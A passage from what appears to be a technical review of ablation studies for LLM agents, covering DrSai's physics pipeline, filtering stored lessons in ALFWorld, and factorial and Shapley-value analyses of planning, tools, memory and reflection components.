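Removing a critic can also fail to show what it adds if other parts of the agent do the same job. *BIOGEN* (2025) describes an agent that interprets gene activity in antibiotic-resistant bacteria, using retrieved scientific evidence and several critics. The model alone had a hallucination score of 0.100. The full agent scored zero, and so did each version with one critic removed. The researchers credit the retrieved evidence, which every version of the agent used. That is plausible, but the remaining critics could also have caught the errors that the missing one would have caught.

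### DrSai's twelve steps

DrSai is an agent for analysing data from BESIII, a particle detector in Beijing. It usually measures a branching fraction, the share of a particle's decays that produce a particular set of other particles. The paper *DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides this measurement into twelve steps, including writing the analysis program, running it on the computing cluster, plotting the results, fitting a curve to count the decays, and calculating the branching fraction.

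Because BESIII's software is complicated and some of its code is private, DrSai's model fills in a structured form instead of writing most of the analysis program itself. The form contains details such as the particles and the selection rules, which a translator inserts into templates written by physicists. The researchers call this layer a domain-specific language, a small language designed for one kind of work. DrSai also retrieves documents, mainly scripts in this language from similar published analyses, and uses a spelling database to convert the many ways of writing a particle's name into one standard identifier.

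He and colleagues removed each part in turn, using DeepSeek-V4-flash and allowing up to nine retries per step.

| Part removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Results improved |
| Domain-specific language | The program-writing stage fell to 0% and later stages failed |
| Spelling database | Later planning and execution failed |

The researchers suggest that retrieval didn't help because the model already knew most of what the documents contained. This would explain why results didn't get worse without retrieval, but not why they improved. The extra text may have distracted the model, which the researchers had already found prone to reasoning too long on steps that needed only a short structured answer. The planner's instructions also fixed the twelve steps, so the documents could change little. A control with unrelated documents of the same length would show whether the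 harm came from the length or the content. He and colleagues expect retrieval to be more useful when the agent has more freedom, for example in choosing how to select events.

"Results" here means completed work, which isn't always correct. The overall success rate counts a run as successful if it produces both the main plot and the fitted plot. In one check on simulated data, DrSai measured a branching fraction of 0.000986 against a true value of 0.000638, a 55% error. The researchers had identified this type of decay as beyond the system's current logic. A run like that could still produce both plots and count as a success, so an ablation scored this way could fail to show the benefit of a component that makes the measurement more accurate.

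### Pipeline dependence

The researchers got the 0% result by disabling the translator without giving the agent another way to produce a program. The next agent in the sequence couldn't run what it received, so the remaining steps had nothing to work on. The result doesn't show that the domain-specific language is indispensable, because removing almost any step from a sequence like this would have the same effect, even if a simple replacement would work just as well.

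A part adds ability if the agent does better with it than with a reasonable substitute. The pipeline merely depends on a part if the other steps need something in that position, whether or not this particular version is any good. To separate the two, a researcher can compare three versions: the full system, one with a simple substitute, and one with the part deleted. The total loss then splits as follows:

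S(full) − S(deleted) = [S(full) − S(substitute)] + [S(substitute) − S(deleted)]

The first bracket is the ability the part adds over the substitute. The second is the ability the substitute restores by keeping the pipeline connected. For DrSai, the substitute could be an agent that writes the analysis program directly, with a tester that can compile it. Suppose the full system succeeds 90% of the time, the version with the substitute 60%, and the version with nothing in that position 0%. The domain-specific language would then add 30 points, and having any working route would account for the other 60.

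The real language may well add more than that, since a model can't easily learn private software. We can't tell from the existing ablation, because it includes only the first and last of the three versions. The same question applies to the spelling database. In place of the database, one could ask the model to write each particle's standard name, which might work nearly as well for common particles.

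The later stages also need their own test. When the program-writing stage is at 0%, later failures don't show whether the language helps with plotting or fitting. The researchers could save a correct program from a successful run, give it to both versions, and start from the next step. This would be like resuming the ScienceWorld simulation from a saved state to test one action check.

### Missing data, saved effort and narrower choices

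What counts as a reasonable substitute depends on what the tool does for the agent.

| What the tool does | Example | What the agent can do without it | A more informative comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies missing data | Public health records in BioStudyBench | Guess from prior knowledge | Keep the search tools and time limit, but block the data |
| Saves effort | ChemCrow's molecular-weight calculator | Calculate the weight in Python | Keep Python, and count errors and cost as well as success |
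| Narrows a choice | Biomni's selector | Search the full list of resources | Keep the needed tools, and vary the number of irrelevant ones |

The usefulness of these tools should also change in different ways as models improve. A stronger model needs less help with work it could do itself, as Fan and colleagues found when the largest Nemotron managed without its file tools. But it still can't know the contents of a new dataset. In BioStudyBench, the four closed models gained 49 points on average from data and tools, compared with 44 for the four open-weight models, even though the closed models started higher. Access to data was worth at least as much to the stronger group, probably because they were better at analysing it. Their gains might have been larger if three of them hadn't scored close to 100%.

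A tool selector's value should depend on the length of the tool list as well as the model. ChemCrow's 18 tools fit easily into a prompt, so a selector might help very little there, whereas Biomni's collection is more than 17 times as large.

Document retrieval can belong in either of the first two rows. A script from an old BESIII paper supplies missing information to a model that has never seen the format, but only saves effort for one that can already use it. He and colleagues ran their retrieval ablation on DeepSeek-V4-flash, which they added during journal review, rather than on the older models they had originally chosen for DrSai. Repeating the ablation on those models would show whether retrieval once helped with these twelve steps but newer models no longer need it, or whether it never helped.

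## Notes and skills carried from one task to the next

DrSai looked up documents that physicists had written. Many agents instead write their own, turning past attempts into notes or skills for later tasks. This lets an agent improve without changing its model, but the agent may be following advice nobody has checked.

Carrying a lesson from one task to the next involves four stages. After a task, the model writes a lesson based on the trajectory, and a filter decides whether to store it. During a later task, the harness retrieves the lessons that best match the situation, and the model has to apply them. Useful experience can be lost at any stage. For instance, Fan and colleagues' coding agents rarely recalled the tool outputs that their harness had saved. Nobody counted how often Voyager reused its stored programs. Deleting the whole store measures the combined effect of all four stages.

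Notes are easier to get right when they are used only within a single task. The phone agent's note of a restaurant's rating only had to be true of that restaurant, and it became irrelevant when the task ended. A lesson for later tasks has to be true of situations the agent hasn't seen, and a wrong one can do damage repeatedly.

Much of the research on such lessons uses ALFWorld, a household simulation. Its six types of task are putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning it, after heating it or after cooling it, moving two objects, and examining an object under a lamp. The agent reads a description of the room and chooses from a list of allowed actions, such as "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", usually with a limit of 50 steps. The standard test set has 134 tasks.

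### Testing a lesson before storing it

*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Anchor that tests each lesson on the decision it came from. After each of 200 practice tasks, the model picks up to five important decisions, labels each as a success to repeat or a mistake to correct, and writes a short lesson about it. The harness then uses the saved prompt for each decision to measure how likely the model is to choose each type of action with and without the lesson.

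The first test is whether the lesson changes the model's behaviour enough to matter. Let P be the probabilities without the lesson, P′ the probabilities with it, and A the average of the two. The size of the change is

M = ½ KL(P ‖ A) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ A)

where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. M is 0 bits if the lesson changes nothing and 1 bit if the two distributions have no actions in common. Lessons from successes need at least 0.05 bits, and corrections need 0.12.

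The second test checks the direction of the change. A lesson from a success must raise the probability of the original action by at least 4 points and leave it as the model's first choice. A correction must lower that action's probability by at least 10 points or make a different action the first choice.

In one example, an agent had to look at an alarm clock under a desk lamp. From the middle of the room, it correctly chose to go to the desk. The model wrote two lessons that applied to this moment.

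| Lesson | Chance of choosing "go to" | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to desk 1 brings you to the objects you need | 83.5% → 99.5% | 0.074 bits | Stored |
| You have reached desk 1, so check that the clock is there | 83.5% → 14.8% | 0.375 bits | Rejected |

The second lesson is good advice for one step later, but given too early, it makes the agent look around instead of walking to the desk. A reader might well approve both lessons, and both would have been stored if the size test were the only check.

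Yin and colleagues built stores with and without these tests, froze them, and ran the agent on 402 test tasks using Qwen3.5-27B.

| Lessons available to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Every lesson it wrote | 73.4% |
| Those that passed the size test | 74.9% |
| Those that passed both tests | 96.3% |
| Both tests, successes only | 86.8% |
| Both tests, corrections only | 83.8% |

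The unfiltered store produced only about a third of the full gain, even though the filtered one held 41% fewer lessons. Having fewer lessons probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the size test also discards lessons but raised success by only 1.5 points (six tasks), which could easily be chance. Adding the direction test raised success by another 21.4 points. To rule out the effect of a smaller store completely, the researchers could delete 41% of the unfiltered lessons at random and rerun the agent.

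Lessons from successes and lessons from corrections partly overlap. Compared with no memory, successes alone raised the success rate by 25.6 percentage points and corrections alone by 22.6, but together they raised it by 35.1. Some overlap was inevitable here, because the sum of the separate gains would have taken the success rate past 100%.

The 402 test tasks are probably the standard 134 attempted three times, so they provide less information than 402 different tasks would. Even with only 134 tasks, the 23-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered stores is far too large to be due to chance.

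The tests can also miss bad lessons. In ALFWorld, they check only the first token of an action, which is roughly its verb, so a lesson that sends the agent to take the wrong object can pass. The model itself also labels which decisions were successes. If it labels a bad decision as good, the direction test will favour a lesson that tells the agent to repeat it.

### How a wrong rule gathers support

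Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue for throwing the lessons away after each task. Their concern is that a wrong rule can produce records that seem to support it. Suppose the following happens:

1. An agent looking for a mug opens eight cabinets, finds the mug in the last one and completes the task.
2. It stores the rule "To find a mug, search all the cabinets first."
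3. On the next mug task, the harness retrieves this rule. The agent opens every cabinet, eventually finds the mug on the countertop, and finishes just within the step limit.
4. The record shows another success that began with the cabinets, so the model writes a second rule: "Start by searching the cabinets."
5. A developer deletes the first rule. The second rule and both records remain, and the model can derive a third rule from them.

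The records appear to confirm the rule because the agent never tried looking on the countertop first.

Wang and colleagues break this process into three probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that the records used to write a new rule come from runs exposed to a bad rule. The second, α, is the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and the third, η, is the chance that the harness stores it. A bad rule passes through the whole cycle with probability q × α × η. If these were 50%, 40% and 80%, this would happen 16% of the times the model wrote a rule. Filters such as Anchor's are designed to reduce η.

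Wang and colleagues' own system reduces η to zero by keeping records of past attempts and their results, but no rules. For each new task, the harness either shows the agent similar records or has the model turn them into temporary guidance, which can be a set of action patterns, a strategy or a list of warnings from failed attempts. The harness chooses mainly by what worked on similar tasks. This prevents bad habits from spreading through stored rules, but they can still spread through the records.

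The researchers compared four kinds of memory on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used three models and ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and froze the memory during testing. The table averages the results across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, each run three times.

| What the agent kept | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Records, plus temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9.3 |
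| Records only | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Rules only | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Records and rules | 49.3% | 9.5 |

Adding stored rules to the records lowered success by about 4 points. But even agents with only the rules did better than a simple agent with no memory, which averaged 40.6%.

The saving in model calls is small, and counting calls ignores the length of each prompt. An agent can also make few calls because it fails early, not because it is efficient. On ScienceWorld, Llama 4 Scout with both records and rules made only 1.2 calls per task and succeeded 7.2% of the time, probably because it often stopped too early.

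A second experiment isolates the effect of storage more cleanly. Both versions wrote guidance for the current task, but only one kept it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

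Storing the guidance hurt in all four cases, and much more with Llama, the weaker model. This supports the recommendation to discard it, but not necessarily the explanation, because old rules also take up space in a limited prompt and may be wrong for the next task even if they were correct for the one that produced them.

The evidence for the cycle itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if agents succeeded less often when the harness retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from runs exposed to a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect too, by up to 55 points. However, a good rule would also look suspect if the harness mostly retrieved it for hard tasks, and so would later rules about the same tasks. A better test would have agents attempt the same tasks with and without a known bad rule, then have the model write new rules from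 each set of records.

The researchers ran the first half of such a test, on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. GPT-5.5 wrote a useful and an incorrect version of each skill. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 40% of tasks with the useful skills, 23% with none and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, that is five more tasks completed with the useful skills and about one fewer with the incorrect ones. The researchers didn't test whether the records from these runs produced more bad rules.

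They also had GPT-5.5 screen each new skill on WebShop, which raised the success rate of the agent that kept only rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened skills to the system with temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A strong model's approval of a skill evidently didn't make it useful to another agent. Anchor's replay test might do better, since it measures how a lesson changes the agent's choices, but nobody has compared the two approaches using the same model. Their ALFWorld results are too close to separate them easily, with Anchor at 96.3% and the system that discards its rules at 96.0%.

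### The right advice for a different task

A correct lesson doesn't help if the harness retrieves it for the wrong task. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch in *HarnessMinusMinus*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a short skill with two paragraphs, one about the task's family, such as heating objects, and one with more general guidance. They then removed or replaced the paragraphs and ran each version three times on 2,133 ALFWorld tasks. There are far more than 134 tasks because they came from the benchmark's large training pool.

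| Text given to the agent | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full skill | 65.7% | 31,400 |
| Family guidance only | 62.0% | 28,700 |
| General guidance only | 49.2% | 38,900 |
| General guidance and another family's guidance | 48.3% | 43,300 |
| No skill | 41.7% | 34,100 |
| Meaningless symbols, same length as the skill | 41.4% | 43,300 |

Extra text didn't help by itself, as the sham control in the last row shows. A closer control used another family's guidance, and its success rate was 17.4 points below the full skill and about 1 point below the general guidance alone. So the family guidance helped because it matched the task, and the wrong family's guidance did little harm.

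The agent used more tokens with the irrelevant advice. It took about 34 steps per task with the wrong family's guidance and 27 with the full skill, and it had to read the extra text at every step. With the full skill, it used fewer tokens than with no skill, because the shorter runs saved more tokens than reading the skill added.

The full skill and the mismatched one differed by 17 to 18 points in all three runs. Jiang and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by resampling the 108 floor plans in the test set, because tasks in the same rooms tend to have similar results. The intervals ran from roughly 14 to 21 points. The three runs used the same tasks, so they are a check on run-to-run variation and don't amount to 6,399 separate tests.

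Even relevant skills can do harm in a harness that hasn't adapted to them. *SkillMAS* (2026) describes a system that develops its skills and its division of work among several agents together. On the 134 standard tasks, the starting version succeeded 76.1% of the time and the final version 94.0%. Putting the final skills into the starting version lowered success to 68.7%, and using the final division of work with the starting skills lowered it to 50.0%. The combined effect of the two changes was about 51 points higher than the sum of their separate effects. The skills and the division of work are co-adapted, and the researchers call this comparison a stress test, not a causal ablation.

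### Three wins or six

Researchers can run thousands of short household tasks, but often only a handful of attempts at long tasks. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, a player builds a deck and makes hundreds of decisions each game. One agent's harness builds a new prompt for each decision from separate kinds of stored information instead of including the whole history, so researchers can easily switch off one kind at a time. At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 of 10 games without a store and 6 of 10 with stored strategic skills.

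The win rate doubled, but this is weak evidence that the skills helped. If they had no effect and the nine wins fell at random among the twenty games, the two versions would still differ by three or more wins about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The plausible range for each win rate is also wide, about 11% to 60% without the store and 31% to 83% with the skills. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the researchers would need nearly 50 games per version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

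A more detailed score could provide more information about each game. *AlphaDefect* (2026) mentions another agent whose developers recorded the average floor it reached, which rose from 18.2 to 28.8 after human demonstrations helped improve its harness. Reaching a later floor isn't the same as winning, but it distinguishes a narrow defeat from an early one.

### Practice tasks that resemble the test

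A store built from practice tasks can contain information about the test, which is called leakage. Leakage is worst when the store includes the test tasks themselves, because it may then hold the answers. It can also be partial. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, some floor plans appear in both the practice and the test tasks, so a note about where an agent found a mug could help in a test, although it would be useless in another house.

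Even when an agent is tested in new rooms, its tasks still come from the same six families. Jiang and colleagues found that a program with handwritten rules and no language model could solve 92.4% of their 710 validation tasks. ALFWorld is regular enough that an agent can score very highly by storing a few procedures. This is real learning, and it would be useful to a robot that does the same chores every day, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent could apply what it learns from one kind of work to another. A stricter test would build the store from five families and test the agent on the sixth.

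Some agents also keep learning during the test. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FISRF*, built an agent for household tasks with two sources of stored knowledge. The first is a "mentor" that retrieves general advice drawn from successful examples. The researchers removed task-specific details, excluded all test examples and kept this store fixed. The second is a set of lessons that grows during the evaluation as the agent corrects its failures on other test tasks. The agent's result on a late task can therefore depend on which tasks came earlier.

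It is reasonable to measure success while the agent keeps updating its store, because an agent in use would also learn as it goes. But the result differs from success with a frozen store, and it depends on the order of the tasks. Failing an early task might teach the agent something that helps with the next fifty, but the same failure would help with none if that task came last.

Sharing a store also makes the usual error bars too narrow, even if the store is frozen, because one unusually good or bad lesson can affect many test tasks. Suppose each of n tasks has an average success rate of p, and any two results from the same store have a correlation of ρ across repeated builds of the store. The variance of the measured success rate is then

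p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 134 tasks and an 80% success rate, the standard error would be 3.5 points if the results were independent. A correlation of only 0.05 between results raises it to 9.6 points, so the 134 tasks give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Testing more tasks with the same store would reduce this error only slightly.

Researchers can measure this variation by building the store several times, with the practice tasks in different orders, and treating each build as one observation. Wang and colleagues ran each version with three seeds. With Llama on ALFWorld, the standard deviation between seeds was 6.1 points when the agent stored its guidance and 2.9 when it discarded it. Early mistakes feeding into later rules could explain the larger deviation, though three seeds are too few to be confident of the difference. Yin and colleagues report one score for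 each version of Anchor, so it's unclear how much its success rate would change if the agent practised on the same 200 tasks in another order.

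## Five components tested in all 32 combinations

Most ablations change one component at a time. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, instead tested every combination of five common components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a form of self-critique). Whether reflection helped depended on which other components were present, although more of this variation is due to chance than first appears.

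### What one-at-a-time tests leave out

Each component can be present or absent, so five components make 2⁵ = 32 versions of the agent. Testing the full agent and the five versions that lack one component covers six of these. Testing the bare agent and the five versions with only one component covers six more. Neither test covers the other 20 versions, which have two or three components.

Testing every combination of components is called a full factorial design. For any one component, the 32 versions form 16 pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ only in whether they include that component. A leave-one-out ablation compares one of these pairs, but if the components interact, the difference may not be the same in the other 15. The average difference over all 16 pairs is the component's main effect. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*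 (2026), a history of the design in medicine, contrasts main effects with separate effects, such as the effect of one treatment with and without a second.

The design makes good use of each run, because all 32 scores are used to estimate the main effect of every component. But each extra component doubles the number of combinations, so testing ten components would require 1,024.

### Five blocks of text

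Liu mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The agent had at most four steps per question. Every part was a short block of instructions in the prompt, and these are the versions for HotpotQA:

- **Planning:** before each action, plan how to find the missing information.
- **Tools:** use these commands to search, look up a keyword or submit an answer.
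- **Memory:** keep track of the facts confirmed so far and what is still missing.
- **Structured reasoning:** at each step, write out the evidence, the gaps in it, the reasoning and the next step.
- **Reflection:** after each result, consider whether it helped and whether to search differently.

So "memory" here is an instruction to keep notes, not a persistent store. Only the tools let the agent do anything new.

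Liu scored HotpotQA answers by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 16 versions with tools averaged 0.204, and the 16 without them averaged 0.043. The best version had tools and none of the other four components.

Liu then reran some of the versions with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Tools alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the full set, and did better on eight of the ten seeds. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

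### Dividing up the credit

Averaging part i's contribution over every order of adding the parts gives its Shapley value:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, v(S) is the score of an agent with the parts in S, and the sum covers every set S that lacks part i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

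With two parts, the calculation is easy to do by hand. The invented coding agent, for example, succeeds 50% of the time with no checks, 65% with a test runner, 62% with self-critique and 67% with both.

| Order of adding | Test runner adds | Self-critique adds |
|---|---|---|
| Test runner first | 15 points | 2 points |
| Self-critique first | 5 points | 12 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 points | 7 points |

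The two Shapley values sum to 17 points, which is the full agent's gain over the bare one. Leave-one-out effects sum to only 7 points here, and add-one-in effects sum to 27. Shapley values always sum to the total gain, even when some components overlap and others depend on each other.

Liu's Shapley values for the 8B model come from one seed:

| Part | HotpotQA (F1) | GSM8K (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
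| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, tools account for 70% of the total when all values are counted as positive. But the tools block also contains the command for submitting an answer, and Liu acknowledges that this inflates its value. The GSM8K values sum to 0.240, the same as the full set's accuracy, so the bare agent must have scored zero. It probably had no proper way to submit an answer, since even a small model can solve some school maths problems. As with DrSai's missing translator, much of the loss comes from breaking a step that everything else depends on.

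### Reflection measured three ways

For the 8B model on HotpotQA, the three measures of reflection disagree:

- **Leave-one-out:** −0.004. The full set scored 0.177, and the full set without reflection scored 0.181.
- **Add-one-in, starting from tools:** −0.040. The score fell from 0.233 to 0.193.
- **Shapley value:** +0.004.

The first two use ten seeds, and only the loss of 0.040 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Someone who ran only the leave-one-out test would conclude that reflection makes no difference, but someone who started with tools would conclude that it does harm.

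To calculate reflection's Shapley value, we can group the 16 pairs by how many other parts the agent already had. Reflection is equally likely to take any of the five positions in the order, so its Shapley value is the average of the five group averages. Liu also published all 32 scores for Llama 3.1 70B, so the table includes the same calculation for the larger model.

| Other parts present | Pairs | Average effect of reflection, 8B | Average effect, 70B |
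|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.003 | −0.022 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.024 | +0.022 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.014 | +0.031 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.028 | +0.022 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.000 | −0.057 |
| **Shapley value** | | **+0.004** | **−0.001** |

At 70B, reflection raised the score in 12 of the 16 pairs, and its main effect was +0.017. Its Shapley value is still about zero because the first and last rows each contain only one pair but count for a fifth of the value, so a chance error in either pair has a large effect.

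The sign also changes between settings:

| Measure of reflection | 8B, HotpotQA | 8B, GSM8K | 70B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to tools alone | −0.040 | +0.11 | +0.072 |
| Removed from the full set | −0.004 | not reported | −0.057 |
| Shapley value | +0.004 | +0.065 | −0.001 |

On GSM8K, the 8B model solved 22% of problems with tools, 33% with tools and reflection, and 43% with tools, reflection and structured reasoning, the best result. Accuracy rose at both steps, which contradicts Liu's claim that a developer adding one component at a time would have stopped at tools alone because every single addition made results worse. Planning lowered accuracy the most, from 42% to 24% when added to the other four components.

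### Ten seeds remove most of the surprises

The GSM8K results, the 70B results and the full sweep behind the 8B Shapley values each come from one seed. For five of the 16 pairs in that sweep, Liu also reports both scores over ten seeds, so we can check how well the reflection effects replicate.

| Parts already present | Effect of reflection, one seed | Effect, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | −0.072 | −0.040 |
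| Tools, memory | +0.024 | −0.034 |
| Tools, structured reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, planning | +0.107 | −0.011 |
| All four others | 0.000 | −0.004 |

The large benefits almost disappear. If we put the ten-seed differences into the Shapley calculation and leave the other 11 pairs unchanged, reflection's value falls from +0.004 to about −0.005, so the +0.004 isn't evidence that reflection helps the 8B model on HotpotQA.

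### Do the effects simply add up?

Liu fitted a model that adds up a fixed effect for each component. It explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores, and still explains 87% when it predicts each score from the other 31. Adding a term for every pair of components raises the first figure to 94% but lowers the second to 75%, which suggests that the extra terms are fitting noise. Liu concludes that developers can assess each component independently.

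Liu also reports that many components help in one combination and hurt in another. Among 325 comparisons of a smaller set with a larger one containing it, a component helped more in the larger set 183 times. In 18 of the 20 most extreme cases, its effect changed from harmful to helpful. Liu therefore concludes that no fixed ranking of the components can be reliable, which is hard to reconcile with assessing each component independently.

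The model's good fit is weak evidence for its estimates of the components with small effects. Whether an agent has tools explains about 86% of the variation by itself, and the other four components together add less than 6 percentage points. Reflection's main effect accounts for about 0.1%, so the model could have the sign of that effect wrong and fit almost as well.

The sign changes are also weak evidence. Liu's paired tests imply that a one-seed difference between two versions has a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.06, larger than most of these effects. In Liu's main example, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when added to tools, but raises it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection. The second figure depends on a version that scored 0.254 in that comparison but averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds. None of the 20 most extreme cases is statistically significant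 after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the 95% interval for the share of such comparisons, 43% to 66%, includes 50%.

The additive model's predictions are typically off by about 0.03, no more than noise of this size would cause. The results are therefore compatible with purely additive effects, but also with real interactions of a few hundredths, which would be enough to change the sign of an effect as weak as reflection's.

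Reflection and structured reasoning are the pair most likely to have a real interaction. Over ten seeds, reflection lowered the tools-only agent's score by 0.040 and structured reasoning lowered it by 0.018. If the effects were additive, using both would have lowered the score by 0.058, but it fell by 0.013. The interaction is therefore +0.045, compared with +0.126 on the original seed. Perhaps reflection is more useful when the model has already written down its evidence.

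### Larger models and the full set

| Model on HotpotQA | Tools alone | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (ten seeds) | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | 0.398 |

The extra instructions did little or no harm to the stronger models, but didn't clearly help them. Liu tested eight versions with Claude Haiku 4.5, and all scored between 0.395 and 0.398.

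Liu emphasises that in every setting, some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set. But a sweep has 31 smaller sets, and the best of them will nearly always beat the full set by chance, even if the extra components do nothing. At 70B, the best set scored 0.441 and the full set 0.372, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The scores of the 16 sets with tools had a standard deviation of 0.028 at 70B, so if the 70B scores are about as noisy as the 8B ones, those sets may all be equally good. The ten-seed comparison between tools alone and the full set is much stronger evidence, though it covers only one model and one benchmark.

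### Would longer tasks give the same answer?

Planning and memory can't help much within a four-step limit. An agent that makes three searches and then answers has little to remember, and it has no time to recover if reflection reveals a mistake. The model was also limited to 256 tokens per step. If it had to write a plan, its evidence and a self-assessment first, it may sometimes have run out of tokens before writing the action. Raising the token limit would show how much of the harm the 256-token cap caused.

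Liu tried to rule out prompt length as the cause by replacing real components with meaningless text. The padded agents scored about 0.03, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 for agents with real components. Agents without tools also score 0.03, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools too. A useful control would keep the tools and add padding of the same length as the planning or reflection block.

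Factorial tests on longer tasks are rare because of their cost. Fan and colleagues, for instance, removed planning and file tools from their coding agents in only one configuration, and say a full factorial test would be needed to learn whether the effects persist in others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests, however, that a few comparisons that each change one part are usually enough to find the first claim that doesn't hold up, provided developers remember that each result applies to the configuration they tested.

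A fractional factorial runs a carefully chosen subset of the combinations in a full factorial. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, ran 8 of the 16 combinations of four parts. Their agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code, wrote input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground flows of water, gas and carbon dioxide. The four parts were document retrieval, a sheet of stored notes, a file checker the agent could call, and an automatic check that stopped it from finishing with an invalid file. The bare agent made more than 80 tool calls per task.

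The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures similarity to a correct set of files. On 17 fairly easy tasks, the four versions with retrieval scored between 0.857 and 0.893, and the four without it scored between 0.910 and 0.921. Retrieval's main effect was −0.037, and the other three parts had main effects of about 0.01 or less. On ten harder tasks, the bare agent scored 0.720, the agent with the two checks 0.781, and the agent with the checks and the notes 0.783. Most of the improvement came from preventing a few runs from ending with an empty or unreadable file, which scores zero. With three runs per version, the notes' extra 0.002 is far too small to interpret.

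Running only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In this design, each pairwise interaction is mixed up with another, so an apparent interaction between retrieval and notes could be due to the two checks. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, plan a better design for a coding agent, using 16 of the 32 combinations of five parts: a permission gate, subagents, a plan mode, a to-do list and a way of shortening the context. They can separate all the pairwise interactions if interactions among three or more parts are negligible. Liu's largest estimated interaction involves three parts (tools, structured reasoning and reflection), but it comes from one seed and its interval runs from almost zero to 0.35.

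### Swapping the model behind each part

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also calculates Shapley values, but its benchmark, CapaBench, changes the model that runs each part of the agent instead of removing the part. The agent always has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Llama 3 8B runs all four at first. The researchers then replace it with a stronger model in every combination of modules, which makes 16 versions. A module's Shapley value is the gain from having the stronger model run it.

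These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the seven kinds of task, in percentage points:

| Module | Maths | Theorem proving | Operating a computer terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3.8 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| Reasoning | 13.1 | 5.7 | 45.8 |
| Action | 44.2 | 66.0 | 7.1 |
| Reflection | 4.2 | 6.9 | −0.8 |

Reflection contributed little with all nine models. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model often can't find the cause of its own mistake without new information. But every version had a reflection module, so these values don't show what an agent would lose without one. The low values could mean that Llama's reflections are already good enough, or that no model's reflections help.

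The reflection values are also less stable than the others. The researchers changed the default model to GPT-3.5 on the robot tasks and checked whether each pair of tested models stayed in the same order. For reasoning, 92% of pairs did, compared with 58% for reflection, which is not much better than the 50% expected from random rankings.

Yang and colleagues also used the Shapley values to choose the best model for each module. The mixture beat every single model on four kinds of task and tied with Claude on two. On maths it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% Qwen2.5 32B scored when it ran all four modules. The values measure how well each model works alongside Llama, not how well the chosen models work together.

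### Memory and reflection on delivery rounds

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, compared different designs for each part on tasks in simulated environments. They didn't run a full factorial or calculate Shapley values, but their tasks are much longer than Liu's. In DeliveryBench, the agent is a food courier scored on profit per hour. It has to choose orders, charge a scooter and meet deadlines, often over more than 100 steps.

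With Qwen3.5 9B, the effect of changing the agent's memory depended on how the agent reasoned. The researchers replaced a simple record of recent steps with MemoryBank, which also stores summaries and general lessons. Profit rose from $12.62 to $19.48 when the model wrote out a chain of reasoning before each action, but fell from $12.64 to $7.49 with ReAct, which alternates short thoughts and actions. With the 27B version, MemoryBank raised profit by about $16 with both methods. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the opposite effects in the smaller model could be partly due to chance.

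The researchers also added two kinds of reflection, Reflexion and Self-Refine, to ReAct. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises each action before taking it.

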